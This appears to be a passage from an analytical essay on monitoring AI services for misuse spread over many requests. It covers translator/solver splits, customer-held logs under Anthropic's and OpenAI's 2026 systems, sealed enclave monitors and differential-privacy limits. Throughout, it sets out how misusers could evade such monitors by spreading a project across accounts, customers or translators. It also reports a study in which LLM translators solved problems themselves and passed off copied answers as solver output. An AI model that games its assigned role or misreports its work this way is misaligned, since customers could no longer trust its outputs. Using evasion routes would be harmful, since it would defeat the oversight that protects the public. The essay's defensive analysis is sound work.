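| Through several translators that share one solver | Not unless the operators combine their logs | Only if they also match their accounts |
| As formal problems sent directly to the solver | No | No |
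| From several people who pool their answers | Yes, if they all use this translator | Only with evidence from outside the log |

The log works best when all four requests come from one account. A monitor can keep an inventory or a running summary for each pseudonym, and both methods caught nearly three-quarters of the simulated attacks in Isak and Dressman's tests. Using a stateless solver doesn't reduce this rate, because neither method relies on the solver's memory. Shared accounts still cause errors.

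A person with several accounts has several pseudonyms. All the requests are in the log, so the monitor can still group them by content, which helped somewhat in the cluster tests. The monitor can do much better if the provider ties each pseudonym to a verified customer instead of an account. Sun and colleagues list reliable identity checks and costs for new identities among the measures that could make monitoring effective. Both make the service harder to use for honest people who have no identity documents or don't want to show them.

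The split design creates a problem when there are several translators. Suppose three companies each run a translator and rent access to the same solver. If a project's four requests reached the three translators at random, one log would contain all of them only 3.7% of the time. All four requests reach the solver, but it keeps no record of them and doesn't receive the sender's identity. The companies could combine their logs, but that would create a larger target for thieves and courts. They could instead exchange only an inventory of capabilities under shared pseudonyms, which reveals less but still requires them to recognise the same customer. The solver's operator could also log the formal problems in a separate component. Without identities, that log would cause the many false blocks of a pooled log, and with identities, the translator would no longer be the only one keeping records.

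Some customers will want to bypass the translator. An engineer at a logistics firm may already have a correct routing file and no reason to describe it in English. Direct submission also fits the safety argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* better than translation by a language model does. But the translator's log won't include these requests. The provider could record the account, the file and the answer at a gateway in front of the solver. It could then count requests and detect repeated probing, but often couldn't determine what a file was for.

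PriCon's results suggest that much would depend on how people write the files. Wang and colleagues measured how well a cloud company could infer a task's purpose, and a monitor at the gateway would have to do the same. It might infer the purpose of most requests that merely lack names and numbers, but of almost no thoroughly reformulated ones. Removing human context to hide a task's purpose from the solver therefore also removes evidence that a check near the solver could use. The provider could limit direct access to customers whose identity and line of work it has verified.

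When several people pool their answers, the log may contain every part of the project without showing that anyone combined them. The two extra fields, the formal problem and the answer, don't help because the service derives both from the user's request, so Sun and colleagues' proof covers them too. To detect this, the operator would need to know how customers used the answers. If the translator's operator also dispatched the delivery vans, for example, it would see which plans its customers carried out. Most services have no such role and would need much more access to their customers' affairs.

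### The translator as the part that models people

If one translator handles all the traffic and users have verified accounts, the design keeps the solver ignorant while still allowing requests to be linked. But it gives users no privacy from the translator's operator. The log groups their plain-language requests under a fixed number, as AOL's file did, and Barbaro and Zeller identified Thelma Arnold from that file without being given her name. All the risks of a linked log remain, including theft, reuse and court orders.

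The log could also give the translator details about particular customers, in addition to the general model of people it already has. The provider can limit this by letting only a separate monitor read old entries, so the model that talks to the customer starts each conversation without them. The monitor will still model people, because it must read their histories and judge what they intend.

Defenders of the design can reply that this knowledge is safer in a weak translator that people can inspect than in a powerful solver. The dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant describe grow with a system's ability to plan and find loopholes, and a small model has less of that ability. ReCast provides some support for this reply. Its rewriter has only 4 billion parameters, and Pei and colleagues trained it on examples written by a much larger model. The training raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points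 and cut the share of leaking requests from 39.75% to 7.95%. ReCast's records are in ordinary text, so a person can read what the system is about to send. But ReCast deals with numerical questions about charts and recordings, which are much easier to put into formal terms than the design of a transit network.

Language models that are supposed to only translate a problem often start solving it too. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks, and told them to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of 2,000 cases, the model did some of the solving in its written reasoning, and in 77% this reasoning contained a complete answer. Such a translator has both a model of people and an ability to solve problems, which the split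 was meant to keep separate.

The translator can also bypass the solver. About 9% of the programs copied some or all of the model's own answer instead of calculating it. When that answer was wrong, all 19 programs that only printed it were wrong too, while 32% of the 84 that searched for a solution independently were correct. A customer who received a copied answer would wrongly believe that the solver had worked it out.

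This behaviour is fairly easy to reduce. Warnings in the instructions cut it by only about a quarter, but Amonkar and colleagues removed 97% of it, with no loss of accuracy, by replacing the values in the problem with placeholders. The program received the real values only when it ran. A bakery's request would then show the translator that three customers need deliveries, but not how much each one needs. In a working service, a separate component would have to find and replace the values in the user's message, but it could be much simpler than the translator.

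Inspection depends on how much of the translator's reasoning the inspector can read. Amonkar and colleagues needed the models' complete written reasoning, so they couldn't study Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini, which give outside users at most a summary. A company can read the full reasoning of its own translator, but customers and independent auditors would need the company's permission. Even full access might not show everything the translator had inferred about a customer, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its output.

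The reply is convincing for narrow tasks with a fixed format, where a small model translates well and a program can check the result. It is weaker for harder problems, because they usually need a more capable translator and the solver can't detect that it was given the wrong problem. Using a small translator also doesn't give the customer more privacy from the company, since its log contains the same requests as a large one's.

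## Can the customer hold the records while the provider runs the monitoring?

The customer could hold the translator's log instead of the company that runs the translator. It would keep the log in its own storage, under its own encryption keys, and let the provider's software read it only to look for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic announced systems of this kind within two weeks of each other in 2026. Neither company splits its service into a translator and a solver, but their logs contain the same plain-language requests that a translator's log would. Many business customers did not want the provider to have those requests.

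### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many businesses used to have zero data retention for every Anthropic model they used. Automated checks examined each prompt and response, and Anthropic then discarded both. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this on 9 June 2026 for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. Under the policy, Anthropic must store all prompts and outputs for 30 days, then delete them automatically unless a safety system has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

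Anthropic's reason was that its classifiers can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. Its examples included espionage and data extortion, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added the theft of business customers' login credentials. The tests described earlier support the general claim that a monitor needs some memory to catch misuse spread over many requests, but neither they nor Anthropic's post points to a particular number of days. The post calls for storage over "a meaningful period of time", and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company never argues that detection needs exactly 30 days.

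Businesses in regulated industries objected more to Anthropic's role in the monitoring than to the monitoring itself. Many have rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the necessary clearance. Storing data with Anthropic would also have required them to tell all their customers about a new data vendor and update contracts.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the data themselves. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could again use the public Mythos-class models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still allowed this for customers' internal business applications and had extended it to Fable 5.2. For about twelve weeks, some customers used these models without the monitoring across requests that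 Anthropic had called necessary in June. The usage policy and the checks on individual requests still applied, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement. The only reason Anthropic gave for it was a smooth transition, though it may have judged that the customers it had approved posed little risk.

### From the prompt to the alert

OpenAI published its design first. It had kept zero data retention for its business customers, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that it too said it needed some context over time to detect risks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), dated 19 August, describes a system called Private Safety Processing:

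1. A customer's request goes to the model, and OpenAI's existing checks examine that exchange by itself.
2. The prompt and response go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it provides the storage and the customer controls the encryption keys.
3. Automated systems read related exchanges together and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
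5. OpenAI decides from this signal whether to enforce its rules. The customer can investigate using its own records, and may show some of them to OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

Anthropic opened a public test version of EFS on 23 November. It follows similar steps:

1. The customer sets up storage with Amazon or Google, supplies the encryption keys and decides who has access.
2. The service moves prompts and responses into this storage. Anthropic says that neither it nor the cloud company keeps a copy afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).
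3. The customer keeps the data for 30 days, and automated software scans it for signs of misuse. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company operates this software, and the data never leaves its environment.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a *Safety Case*. This lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifying numbers of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or responses.
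5. The customer's security team looks up those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, as Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

In September, Anthropic wrote only that flags would go to the customer. By November, Jon Turow, who leads the safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, had said that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Under both companies' arrangements, the provider therefore receives a short signal and the customer keeps the evidence.

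| | Anthropic's rule of June 2026 | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content? | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their clouds | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the keys? | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What does the automated monitor read? | Stored prompts and outputs, together | Related prompts and responses, together | A rolling window of stored prompts and responses |
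| What signal leaves the customer's storage? | None, because the provider already has the content | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who reviews a flag? | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| Who can act on it? | Anthropic | OpenAI and the customer | The customer, and presumably Anthropic under its usage policy |

### What the keys protect

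A monitor can't assess text that it can't decrypt, so the customer has to let the provider's software use the keys. While the software reads the requests, they are unencrypted on the machine, and customer-held keys don't stop the machine's operator from reading them too. Preventing this requires strict control over the software, or hardware such as an enclave, which isolates data from the operator.

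The keys do help at other times. A thief who copies the stored data without the keys can't read it, and the customer can withdraw the keys if it stops trusting the provider. Withdrawing them also switches off the monitor, so a provider has to make access to the data a condition of using the model. As The Stack describes EFS, customers choose where to store the data but must store it and let Anthropic's systems monitor it.

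"Zero data retention" therefore now has a narrower meaning. Previously, the provider kept nothing and its monitoring didn't require the customer to keep anything either. Under EFS, a copy of every prompt and response exists for 30 days, although the provider doesn't hold it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, treats some stored memory as unavoidable in OpenAI's version too, according to the Chinese trade report *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (CBINEWS, 2026). He considers such a system entirely feasible and thinks the difficulty is in verifying it.

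The arrangement also protects the company better than its staff. An employer that stores every request can read what its employees asked, including questions about their health or legal position. For employees, the change may mean only that their own managers, instead of strangers at an AI company, can read a log as revealing as AOL's.

### What customers could use by late November

OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper with it. In late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed the system as an option for customers with zero data retention, who had to set up their own storage. The documentation referred to a guide for the other requirements and to the white paper for further detail, but didn't show how many customers had adopted the system. Consumer ChatGPT plans remained outside it, as The Next Web's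 *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* had reported in August.

OpenAI also began a small trial of a separate feature, Private Inference, which is meant to hide requests from the company even while the model processes them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, dates the announcement to 25 November. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), the feature was still in an early "alpha" stage and had no published price.

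In September, Anthropic had listed Microsoft's cloud alongside Amazon's and Google's for EFS, and had hoped to make the system broadly available in the autumn. The November version was open only to eligible customers and did not yet support Microsoft Foundry.

### OpenAI's exceptions

By default, OpenAI stores prompts and responses from its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, but some features aren't covered, such as those that have to store conversations or files to work. Caching may also leave encrypted intermediate data on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours.

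Three other exceptions apply for safety or legal reasons. First, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags for human review, whatever retention terms the customer has. It says the law requires it to report apparent material of this kind. This exception has little to do with misuse spread over many requests, because a single image is enough to trigger it.

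*Private Retention*, formerly called Eyes Off, lets OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing. OpenAI then keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews the content unless the law requires it. If only the customer could decrypt the logs, OpenAI would need the customer's help to carry out a legally required review. The documentation page doesn't specify who holds the keys in this case, so Private Retention may be weaker than the version with customer-controlled keys that OpenAI previewed in August.

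The documentation adds that under this policy OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests". A sample is useful for estimating how common some kind of misuse is, but much less useful for reconstructing one project. If OpenAI kept a random half of the requests it hadn't flagged, the log would contain all four parts of a four-part project only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time. Even a 90% sample would contain all four only 66% of the time. The documentation doesn't give the sample's size.

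*Safety Retention* goes further. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can make models ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer, again after written notice. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. OpenAI can therefore withdraw zero data retention, with notice, even from customers who chose it because no outsider may see their documents.

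### A stolen key inside an honest company

Suppose a thief copies an access key from an engineering firm and uses it for a harmful project over ten days. The thief's requests go into the firm's storage along with everyone else's. If the monitor flags a pattern in them, the firm's security team can open the transcripts and check whose key was used. The team may find that the key belongs to an employee on leave and cancel it within minutes.

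Customer-held records work well here because the reviewer wants to find the thief and knows things the provider doesn't. For example, an outside reviewer might mistake an authorised security test for an attack, while the firm's own team could check the test schedule. The same reasoning applies when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions, such as by breaking into an internal database to finish a task. The firm knows what it told the agent to do and has good reason to stop it.

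How quickly the monitoring would catch misuse is less certain. Turow told Metz that the software would do "occasional 15-minute scans", which leaves open how often they run and how far back each one looks. If the scans ran once a day, a thief could go undetected for most of a day, although the checks on individual requests would continue. Somebody at the firm then has to read the alert. A bank has staff on duty at night to do this, but a small firm may not.

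Help Net Security points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Whether the firm can keep up depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose its staff and agents have 40,000 harmless conversations with the model each month. If the monitor wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, the security team gets four false alarms a month. At 1.47%, the lowest rate of wrongful refusals in the published cluster tests, it would get 588, or about 28 every working day. Those tests used harmless traffic that resembled attacks, so the rate for an ordinary firm should be lower, but Anthropic hasn't said where in this range EFS's false-alarm rate falls.

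An intruder who controls the firm's cloud account as well as its access key is harder to deal with, because that account holds the records, the alerts and the permission to read them. The provider's copy of the alert is then especially valuable, since nobody inside the firm's systems can delete it. Anthropic could at least phone the firm and ask whether it had seen the case.

### A customer that is itself the misuser

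The arrangement is much weaker when the customer as a whole is pursuing the harmful project. The suspect then stores the evidence, holds the keys, receives the alert and reports the result of its own investigation to the provider.

Such a report tells the provider almost nothing. Suppose that one in ten flagged customers is a misuser, that honest customers report a false alarm as harmless 99% of the time, and that misusers always do so. After a report of "harmless", the probability that the customer is a misuser is

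*(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 10.1%*,

slightly higher than before. An independent reviewer who confirms 90% of real misuse and clears 99% of innocent customers would be far more informative. If that reviewer found the case harmless, the probability would fall to 1.1%, and if the reviewer confirmed it, the probability would rise to 91%.

The provider has only its signal to act on. OpenAI can suspend a customer based on category and severity, but with the figures above, suspending everyone it flagged would cut off nine honest customers for every misuser. An honest customer can then appeal by sharing the relevant requests, but a law firm may be unable to do so without breaching confidentiality, so some honest customers will look as uncooperative as a misuser. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given little detail on how it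 would handle false positives.

Even if a customer shares its records, the provider needs to know that they are complete and unaltered. It could keep a short cryptographic fingerprint of every request and response, mixed with random data so that nobody could work out the text by guessing. When the customer supplied a transcript, the provider would recompute the fingerprint and check that it matched the stored one. The monitor could also use the fingerprints to detect missing records. Neither company's announcement describes such a check, though it would need few resources and reveal hardly any content.

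OpenAI's Safety Retention is the most direct response to a customer suspected of misuse, because it lets OpenAI's staff read flagged requests. But the required notice warns the customer, and a misuser will probably then stop using the affected models. OpenAI may also have no copy of what the customer sent earlier under zero data retention. Safety Retention may therefore end the misuse on OpenAI's service without showing what the customer had already obtained.

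Both companies therefore depend heavily on vetting their customers. OpenAI must approve each organisation before it can have zero data retention, and Anthropic's request page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that filling in the form doesn't guarantee access. Checks on identity and line of business make it unlikely that a group formed for a harmful purpose will get access. They offer less protection against an established company that starts a harmful project later, or one whose senior staff are involved in the misuse.

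### A project spread over several customers

Suppose the four answers A, B, C and D reach one pooling group through four different customers. Each customer stores one ordinary-looking exchange, and none stores the whole project. This is the same problem as having several translators with separate logs, but the logs could number in the hundreds if the provider has hundreds of business customers.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims in its announcement that its monitoring compares one customer with another. Anthropic writes of monitoring "across time and accounts", and OpenAI names people who coordinate across accounts as one of the risks. But a single large customer can have thousands of accounts, so both descriptions would be accurate even if each customer were monitored separately.

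Combining alerts from different customers would not solve the problem. In the earlier cluster-monitor example, five mildly suspicious requests led to a review only because they shared a cluster. If five customers each hold the record of one request, each customer's records contain only one low score and the monitor raises no alert, so the provider has no alerts to combine.

The provider could instead collect scores too low to trigger an alert, along with the vectors that place each request near others on the same subject. It could then rebuild the clusters without the text. But a vector that groups similar requests also reveals what they are about, and the provider would be collecting vectors for a great many innocent requests. Customers who chose the system to keep their data in-house might well object. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, this information would also have to leave an environment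 that currently contains the whole data flow.

Linking one person's activity across customers is difficult too. Some customers are software companies that build Claude into products for other businesses, and one person may use several such products. Cognition, which sells autonomous programming agents, says in Anthropic's post that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". This is good for Cognition's clients, but Anthropic would not learn from Cognition that a Cognition user also used another product built on Claude.

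Even if the provider joined all the records, Sun and colleagues' proof would still apply, so the records would help only as far as they contained traces of a common origin.

How serious this gap is depends on who can use it. Approved businesses are a small and relatively well-known group, and someone spreading a project across four of them would need a person or a stolen credential inside each one. Consumers and most developers still use services that store their requests with the provider, which can read and compare the parts of a project split across several ordinary accounts. The gap will grow if providers extend the arrangement to smaller customers or to products that many unrelated people use.

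### Unpublished performance figures

The announcements and reports on both systems describe who holds the data but give no detection or false-alarm rates. Anthropic illustrates the need for EFS with an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation is evidence that such misuse happens, but not that EFS would catch it.

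Anthropic didn't disclose the length of the rolling window either when it announced EFS, and it can't be inferred from the 30-day storage period. If the monitor examined a week of traffic at a time and carried nothing forward, customers would bear the risk of storing a month of requests, but the monitor could only connect requests made within a week of each other.

Customers' opinions are the main outside evidence so far. More than 100 companies advised Anthropic on the design, and Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS before the public test. In the published comments, customers praise control over storage, keys and review, which they are well placed to judge, but say little about how much misuse the monitor finds. Help Net Security describes the feedback as coming from a self-selected group of large buyers. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, is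 cautious about designs of this type. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a conference talk, he lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Updates are a challenge because a customer who has checked one version of the monitor cannot be certain about the next.

An outside tester could measure detection without reading anybody's requests. The tester would get some customers' consent to plant harmless imitations of divided projects in their traffic, then count how many led to an alert. If the true detection rate were 80%, a test with 100 planted projects would produce between 72 and 88 alerts about 95% of the time, which is precise enough to distinguish a good monitor from a poor one. Spreading some projects over two or more customers would show whether the provider makes comparisons across customers. To measure false alarms, Anthropic could publish totals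 from customers' reports on their Safety Cases, although these totals would include false denials from dishonest customers.

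## Can a monitor remember requests that no person can read?

When customers hold the records, their staff can read them, and so can whoever runs the machine where the monitoring software decrypts them. A *sealed monitor* would keep both from reading them. The provider would store every request encrypted, and only a monitoring program inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment, would get the keys. The program could compare requests over weeks, but no person could read any of them. Tetali argues that this kind of technology can support strong safety checks without making routine human access the default.

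### Isolation, attestation and keys

An enclave protects data while a program is using it. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains, the hardware prevents even the machine's operating system from accessing the enclave's memory. It also disables debugging tools, which would let an administrator watch the program run. The program still works on readable text, because methods for computing on encrypted data aren't yet practical for large AI models.

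Isolation doesn't protect customers' data if the isolated program sends copies to its operator, so customers need to know which program is running. When the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a *measurement*, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key. Before sending any data, the customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with a public list of approved programs. This procedure, called *attestation*, proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless, so outside experts also need to read the code and confirm that compiling it gives the same measurement.

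The remaining component controls the decryption keys. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google built to study how people use AI features. Each upload carries an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it. A key service, running in its own enclave, gives the key only to a program whose measurement matches the policy, so a program the operator has modified gets no key. All of this depends on the chip's manufacturer, which Cheu and colleagues assume doesn't collude with the provider.

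### How a sealed monitor would work

Google's system produces statistics and doesn't look for misuse, but its parts would suit a stateful monitor. For the bakery's account, the process could work like this:

1. The bakery sends its request to an AI model that runs in an enclave.
2. That enclave encrypts the request and the answer, with the bakery's pseudonym inside the encrypted part, and attaches a policy naming the approved monitor. The provider stores the result.
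3. The monitor's enclave gets the key and decrypts the new exchange together with a summary of the bakery's earlier ones, such as an inventory of the capabilities it has received.
4. The monitor updates the summary and encrypts it again. The key service records a checksum, a short code that identifies the latest version.
5. If the summary passes a threshold, the monitor releases a flag containing the pseudonym, a category of harm and a severity level.

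The model has to run in an enclave too, or the provider could read the requests as the model processes them. Meta already does this for some WhatsApp features, and Google for some features on its phones. OpenAI's Private Inference trial also uses isolated hardware, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

Without the checksum, someone who controlled the storage could keep giving the monitor an old summary, and it would never detect that an account had collected A, B and C. In Google's system, a program can make this update a condition for releasing its output. Restarting the key service to erase the checksum would also destroy the keys, so the stored data would become unreadable.

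Expiring keys can also enforce a retention period, because nobody can read the data once the key service has erased the keys. But the service has no fully trusted clock and relies on the operator's, so Cheu and colleagues promise only "best-effort" deletion, which outsiders can't verify.

The existing private services are deliberately designed without the memory a monitor needs. In the October 2026 edition of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the main service has no database, and the phone must resend the conversation history with every request. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that discards a user's data when the session ends. Both companies also hide users' network addresses, at least while choosing a server, and use anonymous sign-in tokens, so that an attacker can't pick out one person's requests. A sealed monitor would have to restore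 a link between sessions, and anyone who broke into it could reach weeks of history.

Encryption doesn't hide everything about the monitor's work either. Cheu and colleagues say information could leak through the length of encrypted data, the timing of programs and their patterns of memory access. If the monitor sent 1% of requests to a slower second judge, much as the cluster monitor did in the tests described earlier, an operator who measured the delays could tell which requests looked suspicious. Meta addresses a similar leak by hiding the amount of traffic between its main service and the models that classify requests. To hide the delays, the monitor could make every answer take equally long, which would slow down the other 99%, or run the second check afterwards, when the user already has the answer.

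### What a flag reveals

A flag with 16 categories and 4 severity levels can take 64 values, so these two fields carry at most log₂(64) = 6 bits of information. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing likewise gives the company only a category and a severity, though its announcement doesn't mention enclaves.

The flag's existence can reveal more than its contents. If the monitor flags one account in 1,000, learning that a particular account was flagged provides about 10 bits of information. Including the time to the second adds up to 21 bits, since a 30-day period contains 2,592,000 seconds. The provider could also match that time to a particular request in its billing records. Giving only the date reduces the 21 bits to about 5.

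A dishonest developer could write a monitor that leaks private data over several flags by encoding it in their categories and severities. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so nine flags could transmit one. The provider can limit this risk by publishing the monitor's source code and allowing each account only one flag a month. However, a second, unrelated project on the same account would then produce no new flag until the next month.

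The measurement should also cover the instructions given to the monitor's language model. If the provider could change them freely, it could define a category as "mentions a particular illness" and learn from the flags which customers had asked about it. But publishing the instructions would reveal to misusers what the monitor looks for. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private and records only their fingerprints in a public log. A fingerprint of the monitor's instructions would show whether they were the same for every customer, but only an auditor with access to the text could tell customers whether they were acceptable.

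### The WhatsApp audit

Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise their messages without making the text available to Meta. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed it before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from twelve weeks of work, of which 8 were of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains four of the most serious ones:

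| Weakness | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave loaded some settings after the measurement | Made it run extra code that copied messages | Strict checks on those settings |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware | Invented a device with access to protected memory | A start-up program that verifies the tables |
| The system trusted the security-patch level that the chip's firmware reported | Passed off old, vulnerable firmware as up to date | A check against the chip manufacturer's signed certificate |
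| Attestation reports contained nothing specific to the connection | Broken into one enclave once, then reused its report indefinitely | A random value from the customer's device in every report |

In each case, the attestation would have looked valid although the protection had failed. A customer who checked every signature would have noticed nothing.

Meta fixed 16 issues completely and 4 partly before the launch. It left 8 of low or informational severity open and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from how Meta had built and deployed the system, not from the idea of enclaves, but expected other companies to make similar mistakes. The audit supports some confidence in the corrected version, though it can't show how many flaws the reviewers missed.

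Some weaknesses come from the hardware. Trail of Bits notes that the AMD technology used by Private Processing doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and the provider owns the building that houses the machines. Meta says that when a model needs several of its current Nvidia chips, data travels between them unencrypted. This could matter for a sealed monitor because, in the tests described earlier, the larger judge gained more from a user's history. A provider might have to choose between a weaker judge that fits on one chip and a stronger one that sends unencrypted data between chips.

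### New versions of the monitor

Security software needs frequent updates, and each one changes the code that customers have checked. Meta releases a new version of its enclave's base software every week, so a customer who examined the system once would face about 50 new versions within a year. Old versions expire after some weeks, and Meta can withdraw a faulty one sooner through a list it publishes every three hours.

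A monitor with memory is harder to update. Suppose the provider discovers a new kind of misuse on day 20 and writes a monitor that can recognise it. Investigators would want to run it on the past 20 days of requests, but under a strict policy only the monitor version that the customer approved at upload can read those requests. The new monitor would have to start with no history. If the policy also allowed any later version that the provider approved, the provider could write one that disclosed the requests.

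A compromise is to accept later versions only after their code has been public for a week, or after an independent auditor has signed them. Urgent security fixes don't fit this rule well. Under its agreements with suppliers, Meta may have to withhold the details of some fixes from researchers, typically for up to 90 days. During that time, outsiders can see that the software has changed but can't inspect the change. A public log also only makes a harmful release discoverable after somebody looks for it, and doesn't prevent the release.

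### Appeals without evidence

If the monitor flags an innocent virologist and the provider suspends her account, she can appeal only by sharing her own copy of the requests, as with customer-held records. To do that, she must have a copy and be allowed to disclose it.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones, a fifth of the innocent users couldn't share their requests and none of the misusers would. Then 209 users would share nothing, and 96% of them would be innocent.

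A second program in another enclave could review the history without a person reading it, but it might repeat the monitor's mistakes. No person would have checked any explanation the virologist received, either.

The provider could also create an emergency key for human reviewers, but then it could no longer truthfully promise that nobody can read the requests. Google ruled this out for Private AI Compute, which is designed to prevent human access even in "break glass" emergencies. A sealed monitor could split the key between the provider and an outside body, so that neither could open a history alone. This would permit a proper appeal, but customers would have to trust the two organisations to use the key rarely and for good reason.

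### Summaries of many users

Some safety questions don't require identifying a user. For example, totals over many users could show whether a kind of misuse is becoming more common or how often a provider's monitor raises alarms.

In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for studying how people use AI. Ted writes in *Research highlight* that Clio had several layers of protection but no provable guarantee of privacy. The post introduces a later paper, *Cliopatra*, on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's.

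Combining many users' data isn't enough to protect them. Cheu and colleagues give the example of a system that reveals the 83rd percentile of the number of groups each user contributes to. The operator mixes Alice's encrypted record with those of 99 fake users, 82 of whom contribute to one group and 17 to two. With the 100 numbers in ascending order, the 83rd is 1 if Alice contributes to one group and 2 if she contributes to two, so the result reveals her number. A rule that hides small groups has the same weakness, because fake users can make a group look large enough.

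Google's approach adds random noise to the totals. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how this works in the company's Recorder app. With users' permission, phones upload some transcripts in encrypted form. A language model inside an enclave assigns each transcript to a topic, and another program counts the topics and adds noise before releasing the counts. Even if a developer asked the model a question designed to single out one user, the published counts would not reveal the answer. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) extends the idea to chatbots. Its system groups conversations and extracts keywords, protecting both steps in a similar way, and a language model then writes the summary.

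These methods hide rare cases and limit each user's influence. In a slide by Tandon (2026), who worked on Google's system, the system releases noisy counts for some topics and withholds them for others. The topics include reminders, business meetings and an "alien encounter". Publishing a topic that only one person had mentioned would expose that person. A new kind of misuse that only one user has tried is just as rare, so the system would have to hide it too.

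The limit on influence, called *clipping*, also hides heavy users. If each account can add at most five refusals to the total, the developer that sent Anthropic over 12,000 test requests would add no more than a customer with five refusals, provided it used one account.

### How well a private alarm can detect one user

*Differential privacy* places the same limit on published results as on training. For user-level privacy, the two sets of records *D* and *D′* differ only in one user's entire history, and any set *S* of results is at most *e^ε* times as likely under *D* as under *D′*.

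Now suppose that the provider computes an alarm about Ann from the results. In *D*, Ann is pursuing a harmful project, and in *D′* she has only ordinary requests. If *S* contains the results that set off the alarm, its probability is the detection rate *r* under *D* and the false-alarm rate *f* under *D′*, so

*r ≤ e^ε × f*.

Lagzdin and Ramage report *ε* = 1 for the Recorder topics, which makes *e^ε* about 2.72. An alarm that goes off for 0.1% of innocent users can therefore catch at most 0.27% of misusers. In the service with ten million accounts and ten harmful projects, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and have less than a 3% chance of catching even one project. More analysis of the published results can't improve this, because the same inequality applies to anything calculated from them.

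Accepting more false alarms doesn't help enough. The inequality also applies to results that don't set off the alarm, which gives

*1 − f ≤ e^ε × (1 − r)*.

To catch 90% of misusers at *ε* = 1, the alarm would have to go off for at least 73% of innocent users.

Some systems, such as the one Cheu and colleagues describe, allow a small extra term *δ*, which raises the detection limit to *e^ε × f + δ*. If *δ* is one in a million, it adds only 0.0001 percentage points.

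### Projects that use several accounts

The guarantee is weaker for a group of accounts than for one. If it protects each account separately and a project uses *k* accounts, the provider can apply the inequality once for each account that changes, which gives

*r ≤ e^(kε) × f*.

Suppose, for example, that the provider counts each account once if it sends a distinctive instruction known from an earlier distillation campaign, and that no innocent account sends it. The system adds random noise, positive or negative, that exceeds any positive *t* with probability *½e^(−εt)*. At *ε* = 1, an alarm that goes off when the noisy count exceeds 6.21 has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

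| Accounts that send the instruction | Upper limit on detection | Chance that this alarm goes off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | None from this formula | 77% |
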